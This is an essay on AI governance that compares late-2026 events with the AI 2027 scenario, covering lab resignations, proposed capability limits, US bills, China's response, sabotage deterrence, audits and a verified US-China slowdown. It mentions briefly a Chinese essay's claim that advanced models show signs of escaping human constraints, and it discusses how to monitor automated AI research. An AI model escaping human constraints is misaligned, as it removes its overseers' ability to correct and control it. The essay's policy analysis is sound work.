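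Some employees have decided they can no longer justify staying. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

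On October 8, 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio recommended such departures more generally in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. But people who check AI systems are already scarce, and those who leave can no longer read the models' work or argue against a release. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed, although he puts the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He considers current models low-risk.

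But leaving can also put pressure on a company. If Amodei is right that companies change their practices to attract safety-minded recruits, they should also fear losing the safety-minded employees they already have. People who leave can tell the public what they saw, and Coxon's warning drew a surge of attention to AI risk. Anthropic promises in its policy that its contracts will not stop former employees from raising safety concerns. A single resignation may achieve little, since the company can hire someone less worried. The pressure would be much greater if many people left together, or credibly threatened to leave unless the company met a particular demand.

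### Limits for everyone

In November, Pachocki proposed a way for companies to slow down without relying on each other's good intentions. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the proposal in the company's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Companies would adopt common limits on how capable their models could become. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

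One proposed measure is pre-training loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text. It is often expressed as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, which in this case is about 2.1. Companies rarely share such data, but OpenAI published its models' loss going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's.

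Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so a company could make the model much better at AI research without changing its loss. Limiting computing power would not be enough either. Kaplan reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

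The kind of limit also affects who gains from it. If every company has to work at half speed, a four-month lead becomes an eight-month lead, because the followers need twice as long to cover the same distance. If every company has to stop at the same level of capability, the leader has to wait there while the others catch up. The leader should therefore prefer a limit on speed, and its rivals should prefer a limit on capability.

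This lends some support to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which notes that the company calling for a slowdown is currently winning the race and argues that the industry should not regulate itself. But OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk, who both run competing companies, responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. Their support would be hard to explain if the plan only protected Anthropic's lead.

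Companies that all want the same limit may still be unable to agree on one, because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement in July asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary.

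## Government reaction: what was forecast and what happened

The AI company employees who signed July's statement were asking for help from the US government, the only institution that can slow every American AI company at once. In AI 2027, the White House also has that power but uses it mainly to help OpenBrain win.

### What AI 2027 assumed

In the story, American officials do little about AI before 2027. By the end of 2026, the Department of Defense has quietly hired OpenBrain to help with cyber operations, data analysis and research, and 10,000 people have protested against AI in Washington.

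The White House starts paying attention in February 2027, when OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2. Officials are most interested in its hacking ability, and AI rises from fifth to second among the administration's priorities. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the president's advisers, who are tech industry leaders, argue that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president instead adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. After China steals Agent-2, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team.

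Kokotajlo and colleagues gave Congress and the courts almost no influence in their scenario, because they expected both to be slow, divided, poorly informed and inclined to defer to the president. OpenBrain's American rivals ask for regulation in July 2027, but by then OpenBrain has the president's support. In October, after the leak, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and the government responds by taking seats on the Oversight Committee. In November, most of the public favours talks with China, but the president still refuses a pause.

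### An earlier reaction in Washington

A frightening incident could instead have led governments to impose strict limits much sooner. They could also have taken over the leading companies, threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects, or done almost nothing.

By December 2026, the United States had clearly done more than that. A bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities reached the House on June 25 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Another followed on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a response to that attack. The second bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies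 would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that there were dozens of AI bills by mid-September. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation.

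The White House acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that companies now effectively need the administration's approval before releasing an advanced model. A White House body called the SI Force has also given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. At the same point in the AI 2027 scenario, the White House has not yet seen Agent-2.

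Other officials used existing powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News (October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. These cases could make companies more careful by increasing the legal consequences of an accident. But a company could avoid accidents that hurt customers or outsiders and still lose track of its own research.

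AI 2027 also predicted that the military and the leading company would grow closer. Instead, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court voted two to one in September to uphold the designation, according to The Next Web (October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The dispute was over which people should control Claude, and resolving it would not show whether a model was misaligned.

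The most direct attempt to stop research came at the end of the year. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, according to Digg (December 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. As in AI 2027, national security concerns moved officials to act, but this was only a request, and it covered only one field.

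*Nationalisation* has not happened. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) gives reasons why it might. RAND found that companies may be unable to protect their models from determined foreign governments without their own government's help, and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. So far, though, the administration has delayed releases, ordered audits and threatened a company's business without taking ownership of any AI company.

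### Research that happens before release

Requiring government approval for model releases does little to limit automated research, because a company can use a model for research long before releasing it, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3 in the scenario AI 2027.

The first laws on advanced AI have a similar weakness. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's code of practice, also from 2025, sets out how companies can comply with its AI Act. Citing all three, Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which figures companies must report. Under SB 53, for example, companies must submit summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they can comply without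 revealing how much of their research is done by AI.

In their study of these gaps, Kwon and Casper also pointed out that a one-time assessment can miss later changes to an internal model, such as Agent-2's daily updates.

In the first week of December, members of Congress published two bills that would go much further, and a third had recently been revised. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

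Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally. It is the first bill to deal directly with the speed of research. Under it, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight, so the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

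Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the limits on research would begin in July 2028. By then, if the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are right and nobody slows down, AI could have replaced human researchers at the AI companies. The act is still a discussion draft, and one of its three sponsors is a Republican. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, proposes a committee of both houses to deal with automated AI research.

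Congress has therefore noticed the problem about a year earlier than in AI 2027, but it may still act too late.

### China's reaction

In AI 2027, the group around DeepCent already uses almost half of China's AI computing power in 2026. In reality, Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are still separate. They may also have less need to steal a model than DeepCent does. The AI Futures Project thinks much of their progress comes from American algorithms and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

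China has expressed more concern about AI in its public statements. On November 3, the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (November 2026). That month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

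The Chinese leader in AI 2027 does not become this frightened until November 2027, so the essay is a reason to think that an agreement might be possible sooner. But the essay does not commit the government to anything, and a country that is behind in the race would benefit from a pause even if its leaders were not frightened.

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's remark "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as evidence that the US government sees AI as a race. The US and Chinese governments also have an official dialogue on AI. Nobody knows whether fear of China would prevent a pause, because China has made no public offer like the one in the story.

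### Threats of sabotage

A country that fears falling behind might attack its rival's AI projects instead of trying to overtake them. Chan and colleagues want governments to decide whether they would try to deter each other from expanding automated research. They cite a 2025 strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose central idea is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an analogy with nuclear deterrence. If each power expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain a decisive lead, it has less reason to try. The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks and escalate to bombing data centres.

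To keep this stable, governments would explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

Deterrence needs a clear sign that someone has crossed the line. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a related plan, argues that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to tell them that a rival's AI was about to become dangerous. Even with eleven weeks of inside access at Anthropic, METR could not say precisely how much the company's progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service would usually know far less, so it might attack a harmless project or wait until the dangerous one had finished.

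In AI 2027, American cyberattacks do almost no damage to DeepCent's isolated main site. If real data centres were as well protected, a government might have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

### Reporting, audits and the power to slow research

Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, suggest that governments start by finding out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would report what share of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. They would also report incidents and explain how they supervise those systems and how they decide to use them more widely.

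Someone would have to check the reports. Independent evaluators could test models before companies used them internally, or work inside the companies permanently, as American nuclear inspectors do at power stations. A government could then limit how much capabilities increase in a given period. It could also work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs without switching off everything else.

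A national government could do all of this to the companies under its control without asking another country. The auditors would need to verify that a company was reporting all of its research and that its monitoring worked. To do so, they would need to see the internal records that Anthropic would not let METR describe in public, so they would have to keep secrets from competitors while telling the government enough to act.

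The strongest objection is that officials could abuse the power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes such abuse easy to imagine. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), a federal court in California found in August that a second designation of the company, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. An official who wanted to punish a company could do much more damage by halting its research than with a designation. Applying the same published limit to every company would reduce this danger, but it would leave less room for judgement about which models are unsafe.

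### Four ways to slow American companies

In the week after the July statement, the AI Futures Project turned these general ideas into specific limits in *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers four options.

| Option | What companies must do | What auditors must check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all their working chips to serve customers | That no chips are training models or running experiments | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
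| Fixed shares | Use at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | How companies use their chips, and that they don't train on customers' data | It buys most of its extra time early, when time is less valuable |
| Older models only | Use AI for research only if it finished training at least nine months ago | Which uses of AI count as AI research | It doesn't reward companies for choosing safer methods |
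| Risk limit | Keep the estimated risk of catastrophe below, for example, 1% a month | Whether the company's whole operation is safe enough | It depends on assessors' judgement, which companies and officials could influence |

For research that could improve both safety and capability, auditors under the second option would only check that the company had published it, with limited exceptions. They would not have to decide which kind it was. A company that used its safety allowance to make models more capable would pay for the work and then share the results with its competitors. However, the publication requirement could also make the safety research less useful, because researchers might avoid experiments that would reveal how the company's best models work.

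The nine-month rule resembles Anthropic's 14-day wait, but its delay is about 20 times as long and applies to everyone. The rule would have little effect if automated research were slow. If research accelerated sharply, it would keep companies from using their newest models to build the next ones. It would also give the public access to many models before companies used them for research.

The AI Futures Project thinks a good version of the risk limit would be best, because it would reward companies for using safer designs and withdrawing a model that misbehaved. But even a limit of 1% a month for each company could be dangerous. If three companies each ran that risk for a year and a half, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The group's own example aims for about 40%, compared with 75% at full speed. American aviation rules, by contrast, allow at most a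 one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Only the American government would have to agree to these limits, although some might need an act of Congress. The limits could let China win the race, but the group estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind and would need about a year to catch up if America stopped, because it would have fewer American advances to copy. If China came too close, American companies could speed up again. They could also use the slowdown to improve their security, since a lead is worth little if China can steal the model that created it.

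This is a reasonable answer for a short slowdown, but it depends on a guess about how much China relies on borrowed discoveries. If Chinese researchers could make the same discoveries themselves, the year gained might shrink to a few months. The AI Futures Project also admits that acting alone would gain at most about a year.

Its members disagree about when to impose strong limits. All of them want the limits in place by the time AI can replace a company's programmers, and some want them now. They all support immediate trials, such as requiring companies to use 5% to 20% of their computing power for published safety research.

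### A verified slowdown with China

A longer delay would need China's agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a recommendation written as a story, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It describes how they could reach an agreement and what they might do with the extra time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the recommendation is meant to slow development enough for the world to be ready.

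The AI Futures Project calls the agreement Plan A, and assumes that each country would cheat if it could. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* how inspectors would locate the chips. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would help inspectors find the rest. Each country would then move its chips to data centres where the other could monitor their use.

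The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. In AI 2027, China has the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100 chips in mid-2026, so hiding 1.5% of them would leave it with about 45,000. The group calculates that a secret project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion.

There are reasons to doubt both numbers. Sales records are useful only if chips stay with their buyers. Hashim and colleagues report that in December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known about it. A much more efficient algorithm could also make 45,000 chips enough, or let someone build a dangerous AI on ordinary hardware. Plan A tries to slow the search for better algorithms, but it also requires researchers to publish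 their work, which could help a secret project.

If the inspections worked, both countries would raise a common limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts, keep them in secure data centres, and use them to study alignment. Alexander expects the agreement to break down eventually, as nuclear treaties have, so the plan tries to finish this work within a decade or two. Each country would be able to destroy the other's computing power, to discourage either from leaving the agreement early.

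*AI 2040* suggests that China might agree to a deal because it is losing and would prefer a guaranteed tie. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China thinks it is losing, since an eight-month gap in AI may not frighten a country that leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. A reply from the *AI 2040* side accepts that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but adds that America would then have more reason to.

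I think Friedman's objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is the hardest to answer, because better inspections would not remove it.

The US government would be least likely to accept the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. The Chinese government would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as a way of holding China back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a separate treaty proposal, acknowledges that its terms would give up America's lead and could expose secrets to inspectors.

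In Abraham and colleagues' model, these terms matter less if both countries fear the dangers of racing more than they value getting ahead. The Qiushi essay and the bills in Congress are signs that fear is growing in both governments, but neither has said it would give up an advantage to reduce the danger.

Even a signed agreement would leave the countries with disputes to settle. In one episode of AI 2040, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree on a ban. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would be unlikely to let a rival threaten their economies without a better procedure for settling disputes. The AI 2040 team replies that they would welcome one, and that even shouting would be an improvement if each country could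 see what the other was building.

The critique also warns that if most work comes to depend on AI, inspectors who can monitor the chips could monitor almost everything people do. Plan A would protect some private use, but a government that wanted the information could drop those protections and keep the rest of the plan.

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox in August, he favoured regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. This would let inspectors gain experience before they had to satisfy a foreign government.

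Some people who doubt the need for a slowdown also want to prepare for one. Fist, Khan and colleagues are less certain that automated research will greatly speed up progress, and they want America to extend its lead. But their report for the Institute for Progress, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop, so even if both governments had started in December 2026, they could not have relied on it before the end of 2027.
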